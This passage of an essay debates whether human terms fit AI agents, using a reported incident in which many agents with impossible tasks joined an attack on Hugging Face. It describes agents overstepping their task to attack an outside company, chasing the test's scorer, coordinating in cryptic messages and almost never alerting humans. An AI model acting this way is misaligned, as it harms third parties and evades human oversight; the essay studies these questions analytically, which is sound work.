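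They also object to invented scenarios that steer a model towards misconduct, as Lins Costa later did in her essay on the blackmail test.

That objection is much weaker here, because nobody wrote a story to provoke the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues also counted how many agents did what, so their conclusions don't rest on a few striking quotations. But they had no control group of similar agents that had solvable tasks or couldn't communicate, so they can't say how much of the behaviour came from the impossible tasks and how much from other agents' influence. AI systems also selected many of the quotations, and OpenAI allowed the investigators to print only 30 passages of reasoning word for word.

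Summerfield and colleagues accept that AI systems might scheme, that written reasoning is suggestive evidence, and that mental terms can be part of a reasonable description. They also accept that their comparison fails in one respect, because AI systems, unlike the chimpanzees, are improving quickly.

### Prediction as a reason to use human terms

In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that human terms are worth using because they predict what agents do. He points to four features of the attack: agents sacrificed themselves for the group, worked on tasks that didn't benefit them, formed a hierarchy of planners and workers, and sometimes argued or refused to cooperate. He says that thinking of agents as broadly human-like explains all four, while thinking of them as ordinary programs requires a new theory for each.

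He compares agents to the chess program Stockfish. Saying that Stockfish is trying to protect its king is a more useful explanation of a move than saying that it is multiplying numbers. Similarly, people say that Amazon wants something, or that Hamlet fears acting too rashly, without believing that a company or a fictional character is conscious.

The agents' mistake about the scorer is a better example than any of his four. Someone who knew only the real rules of the test would have expected the agents to submit their strings. An observer could have anticipated their interest in the scorer only by knowing what they thought the rules were, which is ordinarily called a "belief".

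Goedecke also warns people not to be surprised when agents behave less and less like ordinary programs. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, whom Axios quotes among Patel's critics, says that agents do what their code tells them to do, as water runs down a slope. This may be true of the underlying computation, but nobody wrote code telling the agents to attack Hugging Face. Someone guarding against ordinary software faults would be poorly prepared for a program that keeps trying to get around each obstacle.

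However, Goedecke chose his four examples after the attack, when it was easy to find human parallels. Comparing the agents to people would also have led to some wrong predictions. In a group of 1,200 people, we would expect at least a few to report the others and some to benefit from the group's work without contributing. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried. They also saw little sign of free-riding. Agents often seemed to understand messages that would have been too cryptic for an outsider, perhaps because the sender was a copy of the same model with a similar task. Thinking of the agents as many copies of one model therefore predicts some of their behaviour better than thinking of them as a group of people.

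Goedecke concedes that agents are computer programs and that nobody knows whether they are conscious, but he insists that describing them in human terms doesn't excuse the developer. OpenAI would be responsible if a group of interns had attacked Hugging Face, and he sees no reason why that should change when the attackers are AI agents. The economist Christian Catalini, also quoted by Axios, worries that such terms hide the real cause, which he thinks is training that rewards models for solving benchmark problems. These positions are compatible, because a trained habit can have human-like features.

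### Predictions that would separate the accounts

The two sides could test their accounts by predicting the results of new runs. Suppose an experimenter tells some agents that the others on the board are copies of a rival company's model. The agents should then help the others less if they resemble people who are loyal to their group, but about as much as before if training has given them a general habit of responding to requests.

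The experimenter could also replace words such as "collective" and "sacrifice" in the messages with neutral ones, without changing the requests. If far fewer agents then agreed to risky experiments, the human vocabulary would be part of the cause, as Rao suggests. A third group of agents could be given solvable tasks. If Catalini is right, these agents would mostly solve them and ignore Hugging Face, whereas agents with a strong wish to help their peers might join the attack anyway.

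No single result would settle the dispute, since either side could adjust its account afterwards. A fairer test would have both sides give probabilities for the outcomes of many such variations, then compare their accuracy. By Dennett's standard, human terms would be justified if they led to more accurate predictions than a simpler description did.

### How people ascribe malice to machines

People readily see bad intentions in things that have no mind. In a 1944 experiment, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box. All but one described the shapes as living beings, and many saw the larger triangle as a bully. People who call an AI a bully or a burglar may therefore be showing this tendency more than describing the AI.

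In *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* (2020), Aleksandra Swiderska and Dennis Küster report three experiments, using written scenarios, images and animations, in which participants credited harmful robots with less of a mind than benevolent ones. People often deny mental capacities to human wrongdoers, which psychologists call dehumanisation, and the participants seemed to treat the robots the same way. A reader who learns that "malicious" agents attacked a company may therefore imagine something cold and mindless. The experiments involved fictional robots, though, and people might respond differently to agents that write about altruism and sacrifice.

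Beliefs about a machine's motives can also affect how much people blame its owner. In *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (2023), Bigman, Wilson and colleagues compared reactions to sexist hiring decisions by people and by algorithms. Participants were less outraged when an algorithm had discriminated, because they were less likely to think prejudice had motivated it. They were also less likely to hold the company responsible. The company was therefore blamed less when people saw no motive in the machine, whereas critics of mental language often fear that such language excuses developers. Nobody seems to have tested whether the same is true of a break-in.
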